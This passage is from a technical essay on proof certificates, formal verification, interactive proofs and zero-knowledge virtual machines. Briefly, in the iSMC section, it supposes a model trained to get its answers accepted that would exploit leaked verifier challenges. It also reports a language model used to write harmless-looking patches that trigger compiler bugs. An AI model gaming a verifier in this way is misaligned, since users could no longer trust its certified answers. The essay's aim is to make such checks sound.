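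The shortest-path checker shows why such a proof is worth having. The certificate gives each vertex a distance from the start s and a parent, the previous vertex on a shortest path. Suppose the only way to reach t is an edge of length 7 from s, and edges of length 0 run from t to v and back. A faulty program could output distance 3 for both t and v and name each as the other's parent. Each distance would then equal the parent's distance plus the length of the connecting edge (3 = 3 + 0), and no edge would give a shorter distance. The certificate must therefore also give each vertex's depth, which has to be one more than its parent's. Two vertices can't each be one deeper than the other, so the checker rejects the certificate.

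The guarantee is incomplete because, as Abdulaziz and colleagues point out, the team verified a manual translation of the matching checker into C, not LEDA's own C++ program. The team later dropped VCC, did the whole verification in Isabelle, and added a checker for non-planarity.

### SAT proofs inside Lean

Lean uses the same idea for unsatisfiable formulas. Its tactic bv_decide proves statements about bits and fixed-width integers, such as the 8-bit compiler example above. It translates the negated statement into clauses and runs the SAT solver CaDiCaL, which returns an LRAT proof. A checker written in Lean reads that proof, and Lean's library contains a theorem about the checker:

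if check(F, π) = true, then F is unsatisfiable.

The last step is to show that check(F, π) is true for this formula F and this proof π. Lean's kernel could evaluate the checker step by step, but that is slow for large proofs. The tactic instead compiles the checker, runs it as an ordinary program and accepts the result through an extra axiom, which is much faster but adds Lean's compiler to the trusted base. An older method avoids the extra axiom by turning every line of the LRAT file into logical steps for the kernel, but it produces huge proofs.

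Either way, nobody has to trust CaDiCaL. The Pratt certificates that replaced slow trial division in Lean follow the same pattern for primes.

### AI provers in Lean

Models that write Lean proofs directly have improved quickly on competition mathematics. In 2024, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof solved three of the six problems of the International Mathematical Olympiad, taking up to three days on some. In 2025, ByteDance's Seed-Prover and Harmonic's Aristotle each solved five of that year's six problems with formal proofs.

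In December 2025, ByteDance reported that Seed-Prover 1.5 had proved 88% of PutnamBench, a set of formalised problems from an American undergraduate contest. It also solved 11 of the 12 problems from the 2025 contest within nine hours. It proved 33% of FATE-X, a set of algebra problems at doctoral level and beyond. These results are from 2025, so they probably understate what current systems can do.

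Proofs about programs and control systems are closer to certificates. Trivet's easy cases and LLM2Cert's Lean proofs averaged eight to ten minutes each. A checker for matchings or LRAT files takes far less time per answer than any of these, because people had to search for a general argument only once, when they proved the checker correct.

General formal proofs are worth the effort mainly where no certificate format exists, or where one theorem covers many inputs, as with Liao and colleagues' claims about all integer widths.

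### Verifying the algorithm once

A third option is to prove that the algorithm itself always gives the right answer. Individual answers then need no certificate, so a correct answer is never rejected for lacking one.

Formally proving a program like LEDA's matching algorithm correct used to be far too much work. Abdulaziz (2024), in *A Formal Correctness Proof of Edmonds' Blossom Shrinking Algorithm*, completed the first machine-checked proof of the underlying method, using Isabelle. The proof of the core search needs 16 loop invariants. The LEDA book supplied the equivalent of eight, and Abdulaziz devised the other eight, which show that a failed search always leads to an odd-set cover. The proof covers a mathematical model of the algorithm, and an efficient verified program was still future work in 2024.

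Language models have since made formal proofs easier to produce. Wesselink, Huizing and van de Wetering (2026), in *LLM-Assisted Verification in Dafny*, used Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 to verify 37 published algorithms, mostly for graphs. Dafny is a programming language in which each program has a contract, a formal statement of what it requires and what it delivers. Dafny sends the proof obligations to the solver Z3, but someone has to supply the invariants and lemmas.

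In their workflow, the model first turns the published description into pseudocode and a contract, which a person must approve. It then tests its proposed invariants on a Python version of the program. One test takes a state from a real run, alters it so that the invariants still hold, and executes the loop body. If an invariant then fails, the invariants are too weak for a proof, even if they held in every real run. The model writes the Dafny proof only after these tests.

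The model took a day to verify Edmonds' algorithm, and the human only chose the problem and monitored progress. The file has 3,285 lines and 82 lemmas, and Dafny checks it in 34 seconds. LEDA's developers had estimated that verifying their program would take several person-years, but the tasks differ. The model could draw on the finished Isabelle proof, and it verified a new implementation of the textbook method rather than an optimised program like LEDA's.

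The Hopcroft–Tarjan test for triconnectivity is better evidence, because Wesselink and colleagues know of no earlier machine-checked proof of it. The test decides whether a graph stays connected after the removal of any two vertices. Verifying it took 14 days and 9,731 lines. The verification of a related algorithm, which finds the triconnected components, was still unfinished at 16,658 lines.

Most of the difficulty was not mathematical. A failed obligation could mean that a claim was false, an invariant was too weak, a fact was missing, or Z3 was given too much at once. In one program, hiding irrelevant definitions from Z3 removed all 36 timeouts and cut its work by 93%. Seven other failures remained after every attempt to help Z3, and in all seven the claim was false.

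The study has no controlled comparison with human experts. All the algorithms are well known, so the models had probably seen them in training. The study provides little evidence about new algorithms or existing code written without verification in mind.

Users don't need a certificate for each answer if they can run the verified program, it is fast enough, and they trust Dafny, Z3 and the compiler. Triconnectivity is a good candidate for this approach, because the best certifying algorithm known in 2010 was much slower than the Hopcroft–Tarjan test. The Dafny proof covers the correctness of the answers but not the running time, so someone would still have to measure the program's speed.

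I expect certificates to remain useful for matchings. The fastest known algorithm, by Silvio Micali and Vijay Vazirani, dates from 1980, and Abdulaziz notes that all four peer-reviewed proofs before the latest one had major mistakes. A user who checks an odd-set cover can run that algorithm without waiting for a formal proof. Checking the certificate also catches errors from faulty hardware, and it works when the answer comes from someone else's computer or directly from a language model.

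### Mistakes in the formal statement

The main objection to general proofs is that a prover can prove a theorem correctly and still not answer the user's question, because the formal statement may not match the question. With a fixed certificate format, people write the specification once, and every later answer tests it again. If a model writes a new Lean statement for every question, each statement needs its own review.

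Omitting one word from a definition can change what a formal proof establishes. A set of edges M is a matching if any two different edges in M have no vertex in common. If the model leaves out "different", the condition also compares each edge with itself. Every edge shares vertices with itself, so only the empty set qualifies, and Lean will accept a proof that the empty set is a largest matching in any graph.

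A less drastic failure occurred with a research problem in late 2025, when Aristotle proved in Lean a version of Paul Erdős's question about writing large integers as sums of powers. This version allowed 1 as a power of each base, which made it easier than another version mathematicians had asked about. The theorem was correct, but early reports overstated the result.

Special-purpose checkers can also have this kind of omission, as LEDA's matching checker did, but its developers could repair one definition for all future answers. A shared Lean library offers the same benefit if the model must use the library's definition of a matching rather than write its own.

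Wesselink and colleagues use a lock to guard against changes to the approved contract. The lock records the contract and every definition it depends on, because someone could weaken the contract by editing a definition without changing the contract's text. The lock can't detect a mistake that the reviewer missed. For Edmonds' algorithm, the model wrote the contract, so the result is only as reliable as the human's check of that contract.

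The problem is harder when the input is ordinary language. *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (Koomullil, 2026) attaches Lean certificates to the steps around a language model and leaves the model unverified. Suppose one program splits a medical recommendation into claims, and a second judges whether retrieved documents support or contradict each claim. Lean can prove that the share of contradicted claims stays below a set limit, but not that the recommendation is sound or that the second program judged the documents correctly.

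Koomullil therefore makes each such assumption a named axiom. A certificate counts only if the kernel accepts it and an audit finds no axioms beyond Lean's three standard ones and the declared assumptions. The audit is needed because Lean lets a user fill any gap with the placeholder "sorry", which the kernel accepts as an axiom. The audit would also flag a proof by bv_decide, unless the user declared the extra axiom it uses.

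In a test on questions with planted contradictions, the system caught every contradiction and wrongly blocked 6.4% of the other answers. A text-similarity baseline had to block 26.6% of those answers to catch as many contradictions. Koomullil had revised the hypotheses over several versions of this test, so an independent replication would be more convincing.

Another test required an AI agent to prove that each action on a set of files met stated conditions. The system blocked 67% of planted unsafe actions, compared with 28% for a list of forbidden commands, but this was below the 95% target. The log of unsafe actions that got through showed which conditions were incomplete.

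## Computations without short certificates

Any program with a formal correctness proof can supply a certificate for each answer, but the certificate may be as long as the computation. McConnell and colleagues prove this for deterministic programs that accept every input. On input x, the certifying version of a program P runs P and returns the answer along with the text of P, the proof that P is correct, and a full record of the run. The checker verifies the proof, then follows the record step by step to confirm that P gives this answer on x.

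The user needs the proof because an accurate record alone doesn't show that the answer is correct. But the record has an entry for every step of P, so checking it takes about as long as running P, and a user who accepts the proof could run P instead.

McConnell and colleagues had set out to prove that some programs can't be made certifying without a loss of speed, but their theorem shows the opposite. Although they admit that the construction is impractical, they find the result encouraging for anyone looking for a certifying algorithm. That encouragement is limited, because the theorem gives no reason to expect a certificate that can be checked faster than the program runs.

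If some inputs are illegal, even a long certificate may be impossible. Suppose the task is to run a given program s on an input x, and the input is legal only if s halts on x. Running s is easy, but a certifying algorithm must also halt on illegal inputs, so it would have to solve the halting problem. The proof that this is impossible doesn't depend on any conjecture.

### Exact counts

A refutation proves that a formula has no solutions, one satisfying assignment proves that it has at least one, and k different satisfying assignments prove that it has at least k. To prove that there are exactly k, one can add k clauses that each exclude one of the listed solutions, and then refute the resulting formula.

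Listing every solution is impractical when the count is large. For example, there are 108,776,032,459,082,956,800 Latin squares of order 8, which are 8 × 8 grids in which each of eight symbols appears once in every row and column.

Suppose every exact count of a formula's satisfying assignments had a polynomial-length certificate that a checker could confirm in polynomial time. Then every unsatisfiable formula would have a short refutation, and NP would equal coNP. Such certificates would also prove whether more than half of all assignments satisfy a formula, which nobody knows how to do with short certificates even assuming NP equals coNP.

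Counting solutions can be hard even when deciding whether one exists is easy. Both answers to a 2-SAT question have short certificates, but Leslie Valiant proved in 1979 that counting the solutions of 2-SAT formulas is as hard as counting those of any Boolean formula. Short certificates for these counts would therefore make NP and coNP equal. No such certificates exist if NP and coNP differ, which is conjectured but not proven. Even then, interactive proofs can confirm an exact count without a long certificate.

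### Certified model counters

Some programs count a formula's solutions without listing them. A knowledge compiler turns the formula into a circuit of "and" and "or" nodes, in which the inputs of an "and" node share no variables and the inputs of an "or" node are never true together. A program can then count from the bottom up, multiplying at "and" nodes and adding at "or" nodes, and doubling the count for each variable that a branch leaves free.

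For example, the clauses "a or b" and "not a or c" are equivalent to the circuit

(a and c) or (not a and b).

Each bracket fixes two of the three variables and leaves the third free, so each is true for two assignments. They can't both be true, because they require different values of a, so the count is 2 + 2 = 4.

The certificate consists of the circuit and a proof that it is equivalent to the formula. One half of the proof shows that every solution of the formula makes the circuit true. It does this by refuting the claim that some assignment makes the formula true and the circuit false, and this refutation can be very long. The other half shows that every assignment that makes the circuit true satisfies every clause, which a checker can confirm by going through the circuit once per clause. In the example, when "a and c" is true, a satisfies the first clause and c satisfies the second.

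In *Certified Knowledge Compilation with Application to Formally Verified Model Counting*, Bryant, Nawrocki and colleagues (2025) present CPOG, a format for such certificates. They tested it on 180 formulas from a 2022 competition, of which the compiler D4 could convert 123 into circuits within 4,000 seconds. They fully certified 111 of the 123. For seven more, they proved only that the circuit implies the formula, which makes the circuit's model count a lower bound on the formula's. All their methods failed on the other five. Certification took a median of 12.5 times as long as compilation, and some proof files exceeded 150 gigabytes.

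Proofs of counts need stricter rules than refutations do. A RAT step may remove solutions as long as it leaves at least one, which is harmless in a refutation but changes a count. The formula "x₁ or x₃" has six solutions over the variables x₁, x₂ and x₃. Adding "x₂ or not x₃" is a valid RAT step, because no clause contains "not x₂", but it leaves only four. An earlier certification system relied on DRAT-trim, which allows such steps. Bryant and colleagues confirmed that the system could therefore accept an incorrect circuit from a faulty compiler. Restricting the proofs to RUP steps prevents this.

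The unverified checker that Bryant and colleagues wrote and used for their main results also had a bug. Fichte and Szeider (2026), in *count-catcher*, found that it reported wrong counts for 7 of 91 certificates because of a mistake in its fraction arithmetic. The formally verified checker got all 91 right.

Fichte and Szeider's tool turns CPOG certificates into Lean theorems. It succeeded for 96 of the 180 competition formulas, or 104 with more time to generate certificates. Fichte and Szeider also counted the Latin squares of order 8 by splitting the problem into 737 smaller counts. The certificates for these counts take up 7.9 terabytes, and checking them took 90 hours. A separate Lean proof links the formulas to the definition of a Latin square, so the final theorem is about the squares themselves.

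Such proofs are useful because published counts have been wrong. A 1939 count of Latin squares of order 7 was not corrected until 1948, and a 1996 count of closed knight's tours on a chessboard was corrected in 1997.

### Step-by-step simulation

A simulation, such as a weather model, computes each state from the one before. The obvious certificate for the state after a million steps is the list of states in between, but checking it means repeating the whole simulation. Some processes have shortcuts, like those HornCraft found for its loop with three counters, but these depend on patterns in the particular update rule.

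Nobody knows whether short certificates exist for every simulation. EXP is the class of yes/no questions that can be decided in exponential time. If all of them had certificates of polynomial length that a checker could confirm in polynomial time, NP would equal EXP. Most theorists believe that NP is smaller, but nobody has proved it.

Intermediate states can still reduce checking time. If the certificate contains every thousandth state, 1,000 processors can each check one segment at the same time, though the total work stays the same. Checking a random sample of segments takes less work, but if one of the 1,000 segments is wrong, a sample of ten finds the error only 1% of the time.

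Chaos makes it harder to say what the right answer is. If small differences double at each step, an error of 10⁻¹⁶ grows to about 1 after 53 steps. To certify the state after 1,000 steps, the checker would have to carry about 300 extra decimal digits, and no measurement of a real starting state is that precise. It may still be possible to prove that a computed trajectory stays close to a true one with a slightly different starting point. In 1987 Stephen Hammel, James Yorke and Celso Grebogi showed that some computed chaotic trajectories do so for a long time.

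Rounding also makes simulations hard to check. In standard computer arithmetic, (10¹⁶ + 1) − 10¹⁶ comes out as 0, but (10¹⁶ − 10¹⁶) + 1 comes out as 1. Parallel programs may add numbers in a different order on each run, so a checker that repeats a simulation and compares digits may reject an honest prover's result. Allowing a small tolerance at each step avoids this, but in a chaotic system a dishonest prover could choose errors within the tolerance that lead to a false result. Fixing the order of operations and the rounding makes the run reproducible, but the check then proves only that the program ran correctly, not that its output is close to the true solution.

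### Local and global minima

The value at any feasible point is an upper bound on the minimum. To prove that no feasible point has a lower value, a certificate also needs a matching lower bound. Multipliers provide one for linear programs, and sums of squares provide one for some polynomials. A non-convex problem can have many local minima, and no known type of short certificate proves which one is lowest in every such problem.

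It can be hard to certify that a point is a local minimum, meaning that no permitted point nearby gives the function a lower value. In 1987 Katta Murty and Santosh Kabadi proved that deciding this is NP-hard for quadratic functions with linear constraints. One of their problems asks whether the origin is a local minimum when no variable may be negative. The origin is not a local minimum of x² + y² − 4xy, because the function is 0 there and −2t² at x = y = t. A direction along which the function decreases, such as x = y here, is a short certificate that the origin is not a local minimum. If every local minimum also had a short certificate, NP would equal coNP.

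A graph problem shows why. Give each vertex i a variable xᵢ ≥ 0 and consider

q = k·(sum of all xᵢ² + twice the sum of xᵢxⱼ over all edges) − (sum of all xᵢ)².

Suppose the graph has k + 1 vertices with no edges between them. Setting their variables to t and the others to 0 gives q = k(k + 1)t² − (k + 1)²t² = −(k + 1)t², so the origin is not a local minimum. A theorem of Theodore Motzkin and Ernst Straus implies that the origin is a local minimum if the graph has no such set of vertices. A certificate that the origin is a local minimum would therefore prove that no such set exists. If every graph without such a set had a short proof of this, NP would equal coNP.

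Many local minima that arise in practice are easier to verify. For a smooth function without constraints, a point is a local minimum if the gradient there is zero and the matrix of second derivatives has only positive eigenvalues. The hardness result concerns the worst cases, where simple tests like this one are inconclusive.

### Branch-and-bound logs and the 85,900-city tour

Integer programs are non-convex because their variables must be whole numbers. Since solvers usually split them into cases, a certificate can be a log of those cases. Cheung, Gleixner and Steffy (2016), in *Verifying Integer Programming Results*, designed a format for such logs called VIPR. One of their examples is the system

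2x + 3y ≥ 1, 3x − 4y ≤ 2, −x + 6y ≤ 3,

which has solutions in fractions but none in whole numbers. The proof considers three cases:

- If x ≤ 0 and y ≤ 0, then 2x + 3y ≤ 0, which contradicts the first constraint.
- If x ≤ 0 and y ≥ 1, then −x + 6y ≥ 6, which contradicts the third.
- If x ≥ 1, the second constraint gives 4y ≥ 3x − 2 ≥ 1, so y ≥ 1/4 and therefore y ≥ 1. But adding the second constraint to three times the third gives 14y ≤ 11, a contradiction.

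VIPR represents this as a flat list of inequalities. Each line is an assumption, a combination of earlier lines, a rounding step, or a conclusion that holds in both halves of a split. The checker needs no information about how the solver works. *Certified Constraint Propagation and Dual Proof Analysis* (2024) and *Safe and Verified Gomory Mixed Integer Cuts in a Rational MIP Framework* (2023) use the same format for more advanced solver techniques. The user must still confirm that the file describes the right problem. *A Safe Computational Framework for Integer Programming applied to Chvátal's Conjecture* (2018) warns that it may not.

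Cheung and colleagues note that polynomial-length certificates may not exist for integer programs. This again depends on NP and coNP being different, since short certificates for every infeasible program would make them equal. But a particular log may be long only because the solver didn't find a shorter proof. In an example by Robert Jeroslow, 101 variables must each be 0 or 1, and twice their sum must equal 101. A solver that only splits on single variables can't rule out a case until it has fixed at least 51 of them, so its log needs at least 2⁵¹ cases. With rounding, the proof takes a few lines. The sum would have to be 50.5, but it must be an integer, so it would have to be both at most 50 and at least 51.

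The best-known certificate of this kind is for a travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest round trip through a set of cities. The largest problem in a standard collection has 85,900 cities, which are points from a chip design. A program can add up the length of a proposed tour in a fraction of a second, but that gives only an upper bound on the shortest length. In 2006 David Applegate, William Cook and others finished proving that a tour of length 142,382,641 is optimal. The computation took about 136 years of processor time. They published a certificate and a program to check it in 2009. Unlike VIPR, their method keeps the tree of cases explicit.

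### Graphs that are not isomorphic

Two graphs are isomorphic if relabelling the vertices of one produces the other, and the relabelling is a short certificate. Sometimes a simple difference proves that two graphs are not isomorphic. For example, every vertex has two neighbours in both a ring of six vertices and a pair of separate triangles, but the ring contains no triangle. Other non-isomorphic pairs agree on all such simple tests.

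Most graph isomorphism programs compare canonical forms, which are standard relabellings chosen so that two graphs have the same form exactly when they are isomorphic. In *A Proof System for Graph (Non)-Isomorphism Verification*, Banković, Drecun and Marić (2023) make the program log how it found each form. The search gives one vertex a unique colour, uses it to distinguish other vertices, and repeats this until every vertex has a different colour. Each complete colouring is a candidate relabelling, and fixed rules rank the candidates.

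For every branch that the search skipped, the log has to show either that another branch ranks higher or that a symmetry of the graph makes the skipped branch equivalent to an earlier one. An independent checker confirms these steps. If the certified canonical forms of two graphs differ, the graphs are not isomorphic. Banković and colleagues also proved their rules sound in Isabelle.

Nobody has found polynomial-length certificates for all pairs of non-isomorphic graphs, but theoretical results give more reason for hope than they do for unsatisfiable formulas. An algorithm by László Babai decides isomorphism in quasipolynomial time, which grows only slightly faster than polynomial time, so a record of its run has at most quasipolynomial length. Some widely believed conjectures about randomness imply that polynomial-length certificates exist.

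### What a model can still write

A model can often certify a range when it can't certify an exact value. If a tour has length 1,010 and a set of multipliers proves that every tour has length at least 1,000, the tour is within 1% of the optimum. Listed solutions or a one-sided CPOG proof give a lower bound on the number of solutions to a formula. To get an upper bound, the model can drop clauses until the formula is easy to count, since removing clauses never removes solutions. The specification must then require a range and set its maximum width, because a range from zero to the total number of assignments is always correct.

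Some counts need no certificate if an estimate is enough. If a model claims that 30% of all assignments satisfy a formula, a checker can test 10,000 random assignments. The share that satisfies the formula will be within two percentage points of the true share with probability above 99.9%. Sampling doesn't work when solutions are rare. With one variable for each combination of cell and symbol, fewer than one in 10¹³⁰ assignments describes a Latin square of order 8, so a random sample would almost certainly contain none.

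For exact answers, a solver has to write the long logs, but a model can suggest arguments that shorten them. Permuting the columns and rows of a Latin square gives another Latin square. Each square of order 8 therefore belongs to a family of 8!·7! = 203,212,800, and it is enough to count one member of each family. Fichte and Szeider's Lean proof uses this symmetry. For a new problem, a model could propose a similar symmetry or a parity argument like the one for Jeroslow's example.

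## Interactive proofs and verifiable computation as a fallback

A verifier that can ask random questions can confirm many claims for which nobody knows a short certificate. For example, *iSMC* (Czerner, Esparza and Winslow, 2026) describes a standard protocol for confirming that two graphs are not isomorphic. The verifier secretly picks one of the graphs at random, relabels its vertices at random, and asks the prover which graph it started from. If the graphs are not isomorphic, a powerful enough prover can always answer correctly. If they are isomorphic, the relabelled graph is equally likely to have come from either one, so the prover can only guess. The chance of guessing correctly in 20 independent rounds is less than one in a million.

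Unlike a certificate, a transcript of an interactive proof does not prove the claim to anyone else, because a prover that knew the verifier's choices in advance could have given answers the verifier would accept even if the claim were false.

### The sum-check protocol

Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan published the sum-check protocol in 1992. It lets a verifier check the sum of a polynomial's values over every assignment of 0 or 1 to its variables. With n variables the sum has 2ⁿ terms, but the verifier evaluates the polynomial only once.

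Take g(x₁, x₂) = x₁x₂ + x₁, with all arithmetic modulo the prime 101. Its values at (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1) are 0, 0, 1 and 2, so the sum is 3. The prover can show this as follows:

1. The prover adds up the values for x₂ = 0 and x₂ = 1, leaving x₁ as an unknown X. It sends the result, X + 2X = 3X. The verifier checks that the values of 3X at 0 and 1 add up to 3.
2. The verifier picks a random number from 0 to 100, say 5. Since 3X is 15 at X = 5, the prover must now show that g(5, 0) + g(5, 1) = 15.
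3. The prover sends g(5, X) = 5X + 5. The verifier checks that 5 + 10 = 15.
4. The verifier picks another random number, say 7. The last message gives 5·7 + 5 = 40. The verifier computes g(5, 7) = 35 + 5 = 40 itself and accepts.

Suppose the prover claims that the sum is 4. It can't send 3X, because the message's values at 0 and 1 must add up to 4. It could send 2X + 1, which agrees with 3X only at X = 1. If the first challenge is 5, the prover must then show that g(5, 0) + g(5, 1) is 11, although the correct value is 15. It could send X + 5, which agrees with the correct 5X + 5 only at X = 0. If the second challenge is 7, this message gives 12, but the verifier computes g(5, 7) = 40 and rejects.

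Two different straight lines meet in at most one point, so a cheating prover escapes detection at each challenge with probability at most 1/101. A false sum therefore passes with probability at most 2/101, or about 2%. For n variables with exponents up to d and a prime p, the bound is nd/p. With 100 variables, d = 2 and p = 2⁶¹ − 1, it is below 10⁻¹⁶.

The verifier must also reject messages whose degree is too high, because two different polynomials of high degree can agree at many points. It must keep each challenge secret until the prover has sent its message. A prover that knew the first challenge would be 5 could claim a sum of 4 and send 59X + 23. Modulo 101, this polynomial's values at 0 and 1 add up to 4, and its value at 5 is 15, so the prover could answer honestly from then on.

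To count a formula's satisfying assignments, we can write "not a" as 1 − a, "a and b" as ab, and "a or b" as a + b − ab. The resulting polynomial is 1 at satisfying assignments and 0 at all others, so its sum over all assignments is the count. The protocol can therefore confirm exact counts, which probably have no short certificates in general, and a count of zero proves that the formula is unsatisfiable. The prime has to be larger than the number of assignments because, if it were 101, for example, a count of 101 would be indistinguishable from 0.

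The drawback is that the prover in general has to go through all 2ⁿ assignments, about 10¹⁵ for 50 variables, whereas a SAT solver can often rule out most of them without checking each one.

### The Goldwasser–Kalai–Rothblum protocol

In earlier interactive proofs, the prover needed more than polynomial time even for easy problems. *Delegating Computation* (Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum, 2017, the full version of a 2008 paper) gives a protocol whose prover runs in polynomial time. It applies to a computation written as a layered circuit of addition and multiplication gates, each of which reads two values from the layer before. The verifier starts from the claimed output and works back to the input one layer at a time.

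The protocol represents each layer as a polynomial. For example, a layer with two gates whose values are 3 and 8 becomes 3 + 5t, which equals 3 at t = 0 and 8 at t = 1. If the prover changes the 8 to a 9, the polynomial becomes 3 + 6t, which differs from the correct one everywhere except at t = 0. Checking the polynomial at one random point is therefore almost certain to expose a wrong value anywhere in the layer.

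The value of a layer's polynomial at a random point is a weighted sum over the layer's gates and the pairs of gates they read from. Sum-check reduces a claim about this sum to claims about the previous layer's polynomial at two points, and a short exchange then merges these into a claim about one point. The verifier repeats this until it reaches the input, whose polynomial it can evaluate itself.

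For a circuit with S gates, d layers and an input of length n, the verifier's time is n multiplied by a polynomial in d and log S. This saves a lot of time for computations with few layers, such as matrix products. The protocol can also check a chain of matrix products, whereas Freivalds' test checks one. A simulation in which every step depends on the one before has at least as many layers as steps, so the verifier saves much less time.

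The verifier also has to determine how the gates are connected without reading the whole circuit. It can do this if the circuit is regular enough for a small program to describe it. For irregular circuits, the verifier can do the slow part before it receives the input, but it can use the saved data for only one proof.

### Short proofs without questions

The protocol is sound even against a prover with unlimited computing power, as the definition of a self-proving model requires. But the verifier must interact with the prover, and methods that remove this interaction weaken the soundness guarantee.

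Joe Kilian's 1992 protocol uses a kind of long proof that a verifier can test by reading a few random places. The prover keeps the proof and sends only a short hash computed from the whole text. It then reveals the places the verifier asks for, with evidence that they match the hash. The protocol relies on it being computationally infeasible to find two texts with the same hash.

In 1994, Silvio Micali used a trick by Amos Fiat and Adi Shamir to remove the need for the verifier to send challenges. The prover computes each challenge itself by hashing the messages so far, and anyone can check the finished proof. This assumes that the hash function behaves like a random function. Goldwasser and colleagues cite several results that cast serious doubt on whether any actual hash function can fully do so.

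The prover can now also retry in private. In the example modulo 101, a prover claiming a sum of 4 can vary its messages until the hash produces a helpful challenge, which takes about a hundred attempts. Real systems therefore need an error probability so small that no feasible number of attempts would succeed.

Modern proofs of this kind are called SNARKs (succinct non-interactive arguments of knowledge). According to *Sum-check Is All You Need* (Thaler, 2025), their provers spend most of their time committing to data and proving that it is well-formed, and the fastest provers use sum-check to reduce the time spent on both. Some SNARKs also require trusting that whoever generated the public parameters has deleted the secret numbers used to make them, because anyone who kept those numbers could forge proofs.

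A SNARK can give a short proof that a formula is unsatisfiable. This doesn't imply that NP equals coNP, because the verifier may also accept some proofs of false claims, although finding one should be infeasible.

### Virtual machines that prove a program's run

Writing a computation as a circuit by hand is difficult and error-prone. A zero-knowledge virtual machine (zkVM) instead proves that an ordinary program ran correctly. The program is usually written in Rust and compiled for RISC-V, a simple processor design. "Zero-knowledge" means the proof can keep some of the data secret.

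The machine runs the program and records the registers and memory at every step. A fixed set of equations defines how each instruction must affect the registers and memory, and the prover produces a SNARK showing that the record satisfies these equations. The guarantee also depends on whether the equations describe the processor correctly.

Proving that a program ran correctly takes far more computation than running it. *Verifiable Provenance of Software Artifacts with Zero-Knowledge Compilation* (2026) reports on a small C compiler running inside RISC Zero, a widely used zkVM. The median compilation time for 200 random programs was 78.91 seconds with a proof and 0.0092 seconds without one, a ratio of about 8,600. Proof size grew linearly with source code size.

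Checking is fast by comparison. In *Confidentiality-Preserving Verifiable Business Processes through Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2025), which also used RISC Zero, generating the proof took 99.6% of the running time. Checking took between 0.04 and 0.73 seconds, depending on the size of the proof. Many systems can compress the final proof to a few hundred bytes, but this requires more work from the prover.

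Even 0.04 seconds is longer than the 0.0092 seconds that an ordinary compilation took, so a user who wanted only a correct result would do better to run the compiler. The proof saves time only for long computations, which also need the most computing resources to prove.

Standard compiler optimisations don't reliably reduce proving time. *Evaluating Compiler Optimization Impacts on zkVM Performance* (2025) found that they cut RISC Zero's proving time by more than 2% in 302 cases and raised it by more than 2% in 241.

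### Soundness bugs and miscompiled programs

The soundness theorem doesn't cover mistakes in the equations. *Revealing Semantic Gaps in Zero-Knowledge Virtual Machines via Obligation-Targeted Semantic Fuzzing* (Wen, Ke and colleagues, 2026) describes one in the zkVM OpenVM. An instruction that adds −1 stores it as the 12-bit number 4095, which OpenVM splits into 255 + 15·256. The multiplier of 256 has only four bits, so the equations should have required it to be less than 16, but they didn't. A dishonest prover could replace 15 with 31 and make the instruction use 8191 instead.

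Ordinary tests can't reveal such a bug, because an honest prover still produces the right output. Hochrainer, Wüstholz and Christakis (2025), in *Arguzz*, therefore altered the prover's execution and checked whether the verifier rejected the proof. RISC Zero accepted a proof that 7 divided by 5 leaves remainder 0, because a missing check let the prover use 7 as the divisor. RISC Zero's developers had already commissioned an audit of the system. They fixed the bug and paid a $50,000 reward.

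Hochrainer and colleagues tested six zkVMs and found, in three of them, three soundness bugs and eight bugs that made a zkVM fail on valid programs. Wen and colleagues later found 14 more bugs of these two kinds in six production systems, and all 14 have since been fixed.

Tan, Chaliasos and Donaldson (2026) report in *Proving the Wrong Program* that the payment protocol Payy lost about $1.9 million in September 2026 when one such bug allowed a forged withdrawal. The bug was in the underlying proof system, and Payy's own circuit was correct.

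Tan and colleagues studied another weak point, the compiler. The proof covers the compiled program, so if the compiler translates the source incorrectly, even a correct zkVM will prove the wrong computation. They collected 88 known compiler bugs, 48 of which caused wrong outputs on the zkVM SP1. Existing programs rarely trigger these bugs by accident. For 13 programs, the faulty and repaired compilers produced identical files in 447 of 552 cases. In the other 105, the outputs matched on every tested input.

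An attacker who contributes code can trigger compiler bugs deliberately. For about $40 per project, a language model wrote harmless-looking patches that triggered a known compiler bug in 11 of 20 projects. One patch was for a program that edits signed photos. Its source code was correct, but at one brightness setting the compiled program returned the original image in place of the darkened one. Reviewing the source code would not have caught this error, though a translation validator might have.

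### Interactive certification in a model checker

Interactive proofs can take much less computing when they are designed for one kind of computation. A model checker decides whether a system such as a digital circuit has a given property, for example that it can always return to its starting state. No known type of certificate is short for every such answer. In May 2026 Czerner and colleagues presented iSMC, a model checker that supports its answers with an interactive proof.

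The solver in iSMC represents sets of states as binary decision diagrams, which are compressed tables of logical functions, and combines them in a long series of operations. The prover sends the list of operations and makes claims about the results, such as that two sets are equal. The verifier treats each set as a polynomial and tests the claims at random points, working back from the last operation to the first. It never builds a diagram, which saves a lot of time because a single operation on large diagrams can be slow.

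Czerner and colleagues tested iSMC on the 53 competition problems it could finish within 15 minutes. On average, solving a problem and answering all the verifier's questions took twice as long as just solving it. The verifier never needed more than 3.6 seconds, and the probability of accepting a wrong result was at most 2.54 × 10⁻⁷.

The main drawback is a slower solver. On average, iSMC's solver took 5.84 times as long as NuSMV, an established model checker that doesn't produce certificates, mainly because nobody yet knows how to certify one of NuSMV's most useful operations directly. The verifier also saves little time on problems with many operations on small diagrams.

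To save memory, iSMC can run the protocol from the first operation to the last. But the prover then learns some challenges before it sends the messages that those challenges are meant to test. Czerner and colleagues therefore assume that the prover forgets earlier challenges. This assumption is reasonable for ordinary software that may have bugs, but not for a model trained to get its answers accepted.

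### What a proof of a run certifies

A zkVM proof shows that a particular program produced a particular output from a particular input, but not that the program answers the user's question. For example, a zkVM can prove that a faulty sorting program returned a list of zeros.

A zkVM makes McConnell and colleagues' general certificate more practical because a short proof can replace the full record of the program's run. The user still needs the proof that the program is correct, but only once per program.

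A zkVM can also run a checker. If the program is an LRAT checker and the secret input is a refutation, the proof shows that the checker accepted some refutation of the formula, and the user never has to download that refutation. But the check for Schur number five took 36 years of processor time, and proving it with the overhead measured for the C compiler would take roughly 300,000.

The need for secrecy can justify the computation required to produce a proof for smaller certificates. Tan and colleagues mention that Google used SP1 to support its estimates of what a quantum computer would need to break elliptic-curve cryptography, without publishing its improved designs.

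### Proofs of neural-network inference

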